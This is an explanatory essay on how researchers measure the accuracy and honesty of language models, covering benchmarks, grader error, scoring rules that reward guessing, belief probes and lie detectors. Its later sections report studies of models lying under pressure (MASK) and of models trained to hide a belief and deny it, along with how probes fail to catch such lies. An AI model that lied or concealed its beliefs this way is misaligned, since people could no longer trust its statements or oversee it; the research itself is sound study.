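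Accuracy on such a test measures agreement with the reference answers, so it is a guide to truth only if those answers are mostly true. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) complain that regulators and AI companies often overlook this difference between accuracy and truth. European data-protection authorities, for example, treat higher accuracy as a main remedy for hallucinations, which most AI researchers take to be plausible false statements. Li and colleagues also think higher accuracy can make users less careful, so the remaining errors do more harm.

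### Short questions with one answer

TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. By 2025 leading models scored so well that the test could no longer be used to compare them. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 harder questions with short answers. The paper that introduced it, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), explains that models often write long answers containing dozens of claims, and that even one claim can be hard to check. Short answers are quick to grade, but getting them right doesn't show whether a model is also accurate in long answers.

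*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the original SimpleQA set to 1,000 more varied questions. The original had 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. Each model has to answer from what it learned in training, without searching the web. Another model, GPT-4.1, compares the answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 55.3 per cent correct. The researchers deliberately kept questions that other leading models had missed, so this score doesn't mean it gets nearly half of everyday questions wrong. When models could use search, nearly all their answers were right.

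Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combined four tests, one of which also consists of short questions without search. They built it in several steps:

1. They collected questions on subjects that many users ask about.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and proposed an answer to each, and the researchers kept the questions whose answer had support from a Wikipedia page.
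3. They discarded every question that any of five freely downloadable models answered correctly.
4. Three people checked each remaining answer on the web. They corrected or rejected it if reliable sources contradicted it, and rejected it if they could find no Wikipedia page to support it.

In this test, an answer counts as "true" if Wikipedia supports it and the checkers found no reliable source that contradicts it. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4 per cent of these questions correctly, and 83.8 per cent of a separate set that requires web searches.

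### Errors in the reference answers

Haas and colleagues narrowed SimpleQA to 1,218 questions, then compared the reference answers with other sources. They removed 145 questions, about 12 per cent, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed too much. They also corrected some answers and replaced many exact numbers with ranges. These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score from 54.0 to 58.4 without any change to the model.

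One question on this test asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer was 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, which the old grading rules counted as wrong. For large numbers, the new rules accept answers within about 5 per cent, which here means anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. Accepting an error of 46 visitors seems fair, but the new range also allows an error of 100,000.

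Test problems can contain many errors even in mathematics, where people can check their work by calculation. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. In June 2026 it published a corrected version, which *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes. The update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems, though an error in a problem does not necessarily make its reference answer wrong.

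Such errors matter more as models improve. If 3 per cent of a test's reference answers are wrong, a model that is right half the time loses only about a point and a half. A model that is always right scores 97 per cent, while one whose only mistakes match those in the reference answers scores 100. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had already scored 97.6 per cent on the 43 corrected problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

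Haas and colleagues used models with search, along with the web pages cited in SimpleQA, to find the conflicts in it. Using models to correct a test of models isn't necessarily a mistake. A researcher can take a model's "wrong" answer as a reason to recheck the reference answer, just as the hiker trusted her thermometer over her belief about boiling water. But researchers will mostly recheck the reference answers that models disagree with, so they are likely to miss any mistakes that the models share.

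### Long answers, one claim at a time

An AI system's history of a bridge may contain thirty claims. FActScore, a method introduced in 2023, uses a language model to split an answer into single claims, and a grader then checks each one against Wikipedia. "The council's iron bridge opened in 1932" becomes three claims: that the bridge belongs to the council, that it is iron, and that it opened in 1932. If Wikipedia supports two of them, the answer scores 67 per cent. Later versions search the web for evidence about each claim.

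Here "true" means that the grader found a page supporting the claim. The grader can therefore reject a true claim about an obscure bridge because nobody has written about it online, or accept a false one because a tourist website copied an error from the bridge's plaque. The method also assumes that an answer is accurate if each of its claims is true. But both claims in "The engineer inspected the bridge in May. It collapsed in June" could be true and still give a false impression of the engineer. Li and colleagues list other faults that this kind of checking can miss, such as presenting one side of a dispute as if everybody agreed with it.

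FACTS includes a stricter test of long answers. The model gets a document and a request, such as to summarise a medical study, and must use only that document. Its answer fails if even one claim lacks support in it. This can produce a much lower score than marking each claim separately. If a model gets each claim right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, only about 55 per cent (0.98³⁰) of its thirty-claim answers will be free of error.

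Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on this test, with 74.2 per cent. The test checks an answer's accuracy only against the document, so an answer that repeats an error in the document would pass. An answer can also fail without containing anything false. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this reply, but the graders disqualify it because it evades the question. Without this rule, a model could score well by giving only vague answers.

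The results also bear on whether accuracy on short questions predicts accuracy in long answers, which SimpleQA left open. OpenAI's o3 answered 57 per cent of the short questions correctly without search, but only 36 per cent of its long answers passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31 and 70 per cent. The short questions test what a model has retained, while the long answers test how closely it follows a text. A good score on short questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will summarise the council's minutes correctly.

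### Asking someone who knows the subject

Expert reviewers can notice misleading emphasis or a missing qualification that a claim-by-claim check would not catch. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution, appeared in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies appeared in 20 per cent.

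The 45 per cent figure covers problems with sourcing, context and opinion presented as fact as well as false claims, though it is sometimes taken as the share of answers that were false. The 20 per cent figure is closer to an error rate. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for their audience, and Goldman would want a reader to notice that kind of interest, but they also know their own reporting better than almost anyone else. In such a study, an answer counts as "accurate" if a journalist who knows the story finds no serious error in it.

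In *MonperrusBench*, the computer scientist Martin Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and compared their answers with what he knew. Nobody is better placed to check most of these claims, but he still relies on his memory, and one man's biography covers only a small part of what people ask chatbots about. Anyone can run a similar test with questions about their own town or job.

### When the grader makes mistakes

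Experts are slow and expensive, so most large tests use a language model as the grader. The model only has to compare an answer with a reference answer or a document, which is usually easier than answering the question. Monperrus found that leading models were good at spotting false statements about him that he had already identified. They scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 means catching every false statement without a false alarm.

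Even a fairly good grader can distort a score. Suppose a grader passes 95 per cent of true answers and 20 per cent of false ones. A system answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. The grader passes 380 of the 400 true answers and 120 of the 600 false ones, so the system's score is 500 out of 1,000, or 50 per cent, although it is right only 40 per cent of the time. In general, if a is the system's real accuracy, t the share of true answers that the grader passes and f the share of false ones, then

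score = a × t + (1 − a) × f.

Rearranging this gives a = (score − f) ÷ (t − f). In the example, (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.40, which is the right figure. But a researcher can make this correction only if she knows t and f. If she thought the grader passed 10 per cent of false answers instead of 20, she would calculate an accuracy of 47 per cent. To measure t and f, she needs some other way to find out which answers in a sample are true. Usually she asks people to judge them, so the correction relies on their judgment.

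Cheng and colleagues compared the automatic grader with human checks in the part of FACTS that asks about pictures. People checked the answers sentence by sentence and marked contradictions with the facts. The grader passed 82.3 per cent of the answers in which they found no contradictions, and 21.7 per cent of those in which they found at least one.

For the test with documents, the researchers compared two graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with human judgments of 320 answers. Their figures imply that people found unsupported claims in 68 of these answers, and that Gemini passed 35 of the 68 and GPT-5 passed 22. The published scores average the two graders' results. Averaged this way, the graders passed about 78 per cent of supported answers and 42 per cent of unsupported ones, so a model that never gave a fully supported answer would score about 42 per cent before any deductions for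 evasiveness.

The correction gives an impossible result for o3, whose score of 36.2 per cent on this test would become a real accuracy below zero. Deductions for evasive answers may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that a grader's error rates depend on which model's answers it is grading. Clumsy errors are easier to catch than subtle ones, and a grader tends to miss mistakes that it would make itself. Error rates measured on one sample of 320 answers may therefore not apply to another model. The ranking of models may be more reliable than the scores, but only if the grader is about equally accurate for all of them.

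To find answers that are hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had the same grader mark each answer ten times, with some randomness, and read the answers whose marks varied most. Many of these either were right but added extra information, or hinted at a guess without committing to it. The researchers rewrote the grader's instructions to cover these cases. Like asking a chatbot the same question several times, this method detects only inconsistent judgments and misses errors that are repeated every time.

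Sometimes the grading rule seems doubtful. One FACTS question is about when a pictured locomotive was introduced, and the reference answer is 1949. An AI model's answer dated the line of locomotives to 1939 and the pictured engine to 1945, and the grader counted both dates as contradicting the reference. The 1945 date may well be wrong, but the 1939 date need not conflict with 1949, because a line of locomotives can be older than one of its engines.

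### Running the program and checking the proof

For some tasks, a computer can test an answer without comparing it with a reference text. If a model writes a program that gives the day of the week for any date, a tester can run it on dates whose weekday she knows. A program that passes twenty such tests may still fail on 29 February. People often call a program correct when they mean only that it has passed the tests somebody thought to write.

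Tests can also reject good programs. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software faults for models to repair, with tests to check each repair. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the collection, which The Decoder reported on. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 per cent of the collection, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16 per cent of the whole collection. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model may then reproduce a repair it has seen, so its score is poor evidence of how it would handle a new fault.

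A mathematical proof can cover every case at once. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. Because the kernel checks every step, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, or how unreliable they usually are. Mathematicians still have to trust the axioms and the kernel, but they have examined both far more carefully than any ordinary proof.

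The kernel cannot tell whether the formal theorem says what its author meant. Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might write it formally as follows:

For every number n, there are primes p and q, both greater than n, that differ by at most 2.

This statement looks like the twin prime conjecture but isn't, because it doesn't require p and q to be different primes. A proof can let p and q be the same prime and use Euclid's result that there is always a larger prime. The kernel would rightly accept this proof, because the statement is true.

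Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference on AI safety, defines verification as giving reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification is what people need. A formal proof can settle verification almost completely, but validation requires someone who understands the subject to read the statement being proved and its definitions. Often there is no formal statement to prove, because a claim such as the opening date of a bridge cannot be derived from axioms.

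The difference became important for reviewers on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost fourteen years to finish. Where there is a Lean proof, the kernel checks the derivation and she can concentrate on whether the formal theorem matches the claim in the paper. For the other manuscripts, she has to check the argument herself.

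### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Even with perfect reference answers and a perfect grader, a test can give the less trustworthy system a higher score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests do this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 per cent chance of correctly guessing the year a bridge opened, its expected score is 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it declines. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. On a test of 100 questions, a model that reliably answers 60 and declines the rest scores 60. A model that also guesses on the other 40, with a one-in-ten chance each time, would on average score 64 and give 36 false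 answers.

If a wrong answer loses L points and the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p), which is above 0 only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With penalties of 3 and 9, the thresholds are 75 and 90 per cent. The model with a 30 per cent chance would lose 0.4 points on average by guessing, even with a penalty of 1.

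The table shows how much the rule matters. It gives the results of Haas and colleagues per 100 questions, with the scores each model would have received under two penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | −50.5 | −197.5 |
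| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 2.9 | −29.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | −5.8 | −52.0 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as either. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Claude Opus 4 ranks first among the five models, but a program that declined every question would score 0 and beat them all. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty.

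The SimpleQA paper had anticipated this problem. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right (c) with its success rate on the questions it attempts. The score equals 2c ÷ (1 + a), where a is the share of questions attempted. But a guess still raises this score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6 per cent, so any guess with a better than 28 per cent chance of being right would have raised its score.

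Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, in which a model grades answers on a ten-point scale, might give some. Developers choose and adjust models partly by their scores on such tests, so they are likely to end up with models that guess.

The paper gives a separate explanation for why models make false statements in the first place. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Under certain assumptions, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but scoring by accuracy discourages that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary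 for general readers, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, but that false statements are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

The mathematics shows that the tests reward guessing, but not that this is why today's models guess, which depends on how companies develop them. Scoring can encourage guessing more directly through a common training method, in which a program rewards the model for each right answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point out that this method usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as the tests do. They told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined to answer less than 1 per cent of the time, although more than 10 per cent of their answers were wrong.

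Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They put SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in each question. These models did decline to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough, and all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9.

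The researchers then tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers each question twice and declines to give an answer if it judges the two inconsistent. In the ordinary test this reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score at every penalty, with a slight adaptation for the case without one. Kalai and colleagues therefore want existing tests to state their penalties. They don't claim that one penalty suits every use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

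Declining to answer is useful only if a model mostly declines where it would have been wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by training a small model on mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model got 88.6 per cent right and 11.4 per cent wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6 per cent right and 6.25 per cent wrong, so it avoided about five wrong answers for each right answer it lost. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75 per cent, but the model declined about a third of the problems and lost roughly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. In another experiment, on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle.

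*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern when training gives some credit for declining to answer. Moderate credit greatly reduced wrong answers with little loss of performance, especially in larger models. These experiments are good evidence that scoring rules affect how often a model guesses, though the models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained were far smaller than the leading ones. The training also needed reference answers, because a program must compare an answer with the right one before it can penalise a mistake.

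## Can one tell whether an AI system says what it believes?

Suppose the bridge opened in 1932 and the plaque wrongly gives 1931. A guide who trusts the plaque tells tourists that date. Her statement is false, but she is honest because she says what she believes. A second guide also trusts the plaque, but when a rival asks him for the date, he answers 1932, hoping to plant a mistake in the rival's guidebook. He is trying to lie but tells the truth by accident.

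A speaker is truthful if what she says is true, and honest if she says what she believes to be true. That gives four combinations:

| | Believes it opened in 1932 | Believes it opened in 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Says 1932 | truthful and honest | truthful but dishonest |
| Says 1931 | neither truthful nor honest | honest but not truthful |

A test that compares answers with reference answers can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns, so a liar whose answer happens to be correct gets full marks. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that AI developers often present such tests as tests of honesty. In 2023, for example, Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as checking whether models provide "accurate and factual information". A model can do better on such a test by learning more facts, without becoming more honest.

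To tell the columns apart, a tester has to find out what the system believes. She therefore needs a criterion for belief as well as one for truth, and some researchers doubt that a language model has any beliefs.

### Do language models have beliefs?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything", because all it does is predict sequences of words. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for finding out truths, but people do find out truths, partly because doing so helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, a model might represent which statements are true because this helps it predict text. The reply shows only that models could have beliefs.

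Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned part of this idea into an experiment. They gave models a patient's medical data and asked 16 different questions about chronic kidney disease. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision about testing the patient, and some offered a bet at stated odds. If a single degree of belief, z, lies behind all the answers, then the answers to some questions should predict the answers to the others. For yes/no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

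log-odds of answering yes = a + b × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and a and b are fixed for each question. They estimated a and b from one set of patients. For new patients, they worked out z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They did the same with a party game about hidden roles and with forecasts of social science experiments.

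For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. So it is useful to describe the strongest models as having beliefs, at least about yes/no questions like these. But the experiment shows only that a model's answers are consistent, and they could be consistent without being sincere. If a spy stuck to his cover story, this method would recover the opinions of the character he was playing.

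Smolin and Wilder also let models reason for a while before asking the questions, and found that the inferred beliefs changed as the models reasoned. So it may sometimes be better to attribute a belief to a model in a particular conversation than to the model in general.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering her money for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive money and may not care about it. Researchers do have an advantage with models that they lack with people. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of steps, called layers. Anyone who can run the model on her own computers can record every one of these numbers, or change them and see what happens. Herrmann and Levinstein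 therefore look for beliefs in the activations, and set four standards for counting something there as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the beliefs we read off should mostly be true. Otherwise they could not help to explain why the model does so well.
- **Coherence.** If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.
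- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading beliefs should work for the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the belief in producing its output. Suppose we alter the activations that seem to mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, so that they mark it as false. If the model then recommends going out in the rain with a newspaper over one's head, it was probably using them.

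All four are matters of degree. Uniformity is the easiest to question, since a model could represent truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because researchers could make little practical use of a belief they had to look for in a new place each time. They mention weak evidence that models fall short of uniformity. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed for sentences containing "not".

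The accuracy standard brings back the problem of the criterion. To apply the standard, researchers need a list of truths that nobody seriously disputes. This excludes questions such as whether string theory is correct or whether people have free will, even though researchers might want to know what a model believes about them. A model with a coherent but mostly false picture of the world would fail the standard, so researchers might conclude that it had no beliefs.

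### Asking with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues avoid looking inside the model. They define its belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the conversation encourages it to lie, provided it answers related questions consistently. Their test, MASK, has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim such as that the poverty rate in the United States was above 5 per cent in 2020. It works as follows:

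1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to make a false statement. It might, for instance, have to write a press release for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
2. In separate conversations, the testers ask about the same claim neutrally, three times. For yes/no claims, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model reads each answer and records which version of the claim it supports, if any.
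4. A program compares the results. If the answer under pressure contradicts a consistent neutral answer, it counts as a lie. The program also compares the neutral answer with the truth, which gives a separate score for accuracy.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. No model was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent. The rest were mostly evasions. The honesty score does not count these as lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models lie. The contrast between the two correlations is still good evidence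 that accuracy and honesty are different properties.

When people labelled 150 of the answers by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time. It is also unclear whether "lie" is the right word. Lying normally requires an intention to deceive, and MASK writes this intention into its scenarios without checking whether the model has it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that some of the prompts ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A ghostwriter who does that is helping someone to deceive, but it is less clear that she is asserting anything herself, and the same doubt applies to chatbots generally.

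A more basic objection is that the neutral answer may not be what the model believes. Asking the question three times does not detect a falsehood that the model was trained to repeat in every setting. If a company trained its chatbot to deny a fault in one of its products, the chatbot would deny it with and without pressure, and MASK would count both answers as honest.

The pressure might also change the belief itself. Cooney, Africa and Irving note in *Did you lie?* (2026) that a model told to play a character may sincerely adopt the character's false beliefs, so its answer would not be a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out obvious fiction and any prompt that claims to offer new evidence. But Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs can shift during a single piece of reasoning, so an answer from one conversation is at best indirect evidence of what the model believes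 in another.

### Probes and their labels

A model's answers may be insincere, so researchers look for a sign of truth or falsehood in its activations. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. To train one, they run a few thousand sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" through the model, record the activations for each, and label each sentence true or false. Then they adjust the probe until its output is close to 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. They can then test it on sentences it has not seen.

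The researchers label sentences according to what they themselves take to be true. They use easy sentences and assume that the model agrees with them, but the probe might have learned to detect any feature that the true sentences share. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, for example, had trained probes that did very well on sentences without negations. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", and accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences, so the probes had not detected truth.

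Negations are easy to add, but it is much harder to rule out that a probe is detecting a feature such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. Nearly every sentence uncontroversial enough to label has either all of these features or none. Sentences about disputed or obscure questions can have some of them without the others, and those are the questions on which a working probe would be most useful.

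### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They started from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes/no question they wrote two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

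(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe could minimise it by always outputting 0.5 and 0.5. The second part penalises this, because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. A probe that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues then preceded each question with a series of wrongly answered ones. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but did not lower the probe's accuracy.

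Training sorts the questions into two groups but, as the method's designers pointed out, does not show which group has the answer "yes", because a probe that outputs 0.1 and 0.9 has the same loss as one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1. Similarly, rates of agreement among sources cannot show whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which required knowing the right answers.

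They add that sentences containing "and" could in principle show which way round the labels "true" and "false" should go. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. If we swap the labels throughout, the same sentence is labelled "false" only if both parts are labelled "false", which is how "or" behaves. Someone who knows that the word means "and" can therefore tell which labelling is right, but this knowledge also comes from outside the activations.

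### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the problem goes well beyond a choice between two labels. For any division of the questions into two groups, such as those with an even number of letters and those with an odd number, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question in one group and the reverse for the other. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A probe that counts letters would therefore score as well as one that detects truth. This resembles Russell's complaint that a falsehood about Jane Austen can cohere perfectly with a suitably chosen set of propositions.

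The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, because that depends on what stands out most in the activations. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, probes had to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative, which they normally did well. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many probes instead predicted perfectly which word had been added.

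In another experiment, the text included a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. The text introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so a defender of the method could say that the model had come to believe her, but that defence does not apply to the banana experiment. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to face the same difficulty, because a model that represents its own view of a question may also represent the views of the characters in its text.

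### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

More recent probes have the narrower task of detecting when a model is lying. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging only 1 per cent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work and found an error in how the released program set the threshold for calling something a lie. With the error corrected, the figure was 73.2 per cent.

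They then compared four detectors. Two are probes, the one from 2025 and a new one that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?" The third asks the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions after a suspected lie and looks for telltale patterns in the probabilities of the answers. The fourth is another language model that reads the written reasoning of the model being tested.

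Cooney and colleagues first tested the four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie about trivia. For each model, they used only questions that it answered correctly when asked neutrally. All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which suggests that stronger models represent their own dishonesty more clearly.

A model that has learned to lie in training is more worrying than one instructed to lie in its prompt, but tests for it are difficult to build. A model trained to say "the sky is green" is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found little evidence that most of them had the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

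So they trained 13 models of their own. Some, for example, learned to treat the user as a woman while denying that they knew the user's sex. In testing, the researchers discarded any answer whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also checked whether the models acted on the belief in new tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's sex. The better of their two base models did so in 78 per cent of these tasks.

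The detectors that read activations or probabilities did much worse on these models. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from 2025 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

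The 2025 probe still scored lies higher than honest answers about three-quarters of the time, so part of its failure probably comes from a badly placed threshold. The detector that reads the written reasoning scored 0.82, but its task was easier because the researchers had kept only answers for which that reasoning revealed the belief.

This last problem is hard to avoid. Testing a lie detector requires known lies, and one can only know that a model is lying if one already knows what it believes. Cooney and colleagues write that "demonstrating an alternative belief is itself a form of lie detection". Their tests can therefore only include lies that some existing method can recognise. Liars' Bench, another collection of examples, relies on the same kind of evidence as MASK. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that Liars' Bench counts a reply as a lie if the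 model was instructed to deceive and got wrong something that it otherwise gets right.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can justify high confidence about what a model believes. They think a detector may still be useful alongside other checks, because an auditor who only wants to know which answers to investigate can tolerate many false alarms.

### Asking the model about itself

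Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, but Ren and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4o. After it had answered under pressure, they asked it, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its last answer had been honest. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases. This agreement gives MASK some support, but both measures depend on what the model outputs without pressure, so neither would detect a falsehood that the model repeats in every setting.

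Even a correct self-description may not come from introspection. A man who says he took the train because it was cheaper may be right even if he is only repeating what people usually say about trains. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore requires an introspective description to be accurate and to be caused by the process it describes.

The researchers trained models to make choices for 100 invented characters. They gave each character five hidden weights, chosen at random so that common sense would not help in guessing them. One character, Gregor Samsa, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and only a little about its price. In training, the model saw pairs of washing machines and learned which one he would pick, but never saw the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed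 each feature, then compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. Early in training, the weights in its choices already correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its descriptions correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything. Atkinson and colleagues thus had two versions of one model that behaved similarly, but only the later version could report accurately on what it was doing.

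The two versions stored the preferences in different places. When the researchers removed what the model had learned one layer at a time, the accurate version lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. A smaller model could not describe itself accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The researchers suggest that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough for the layers that produce descriptions to use them.

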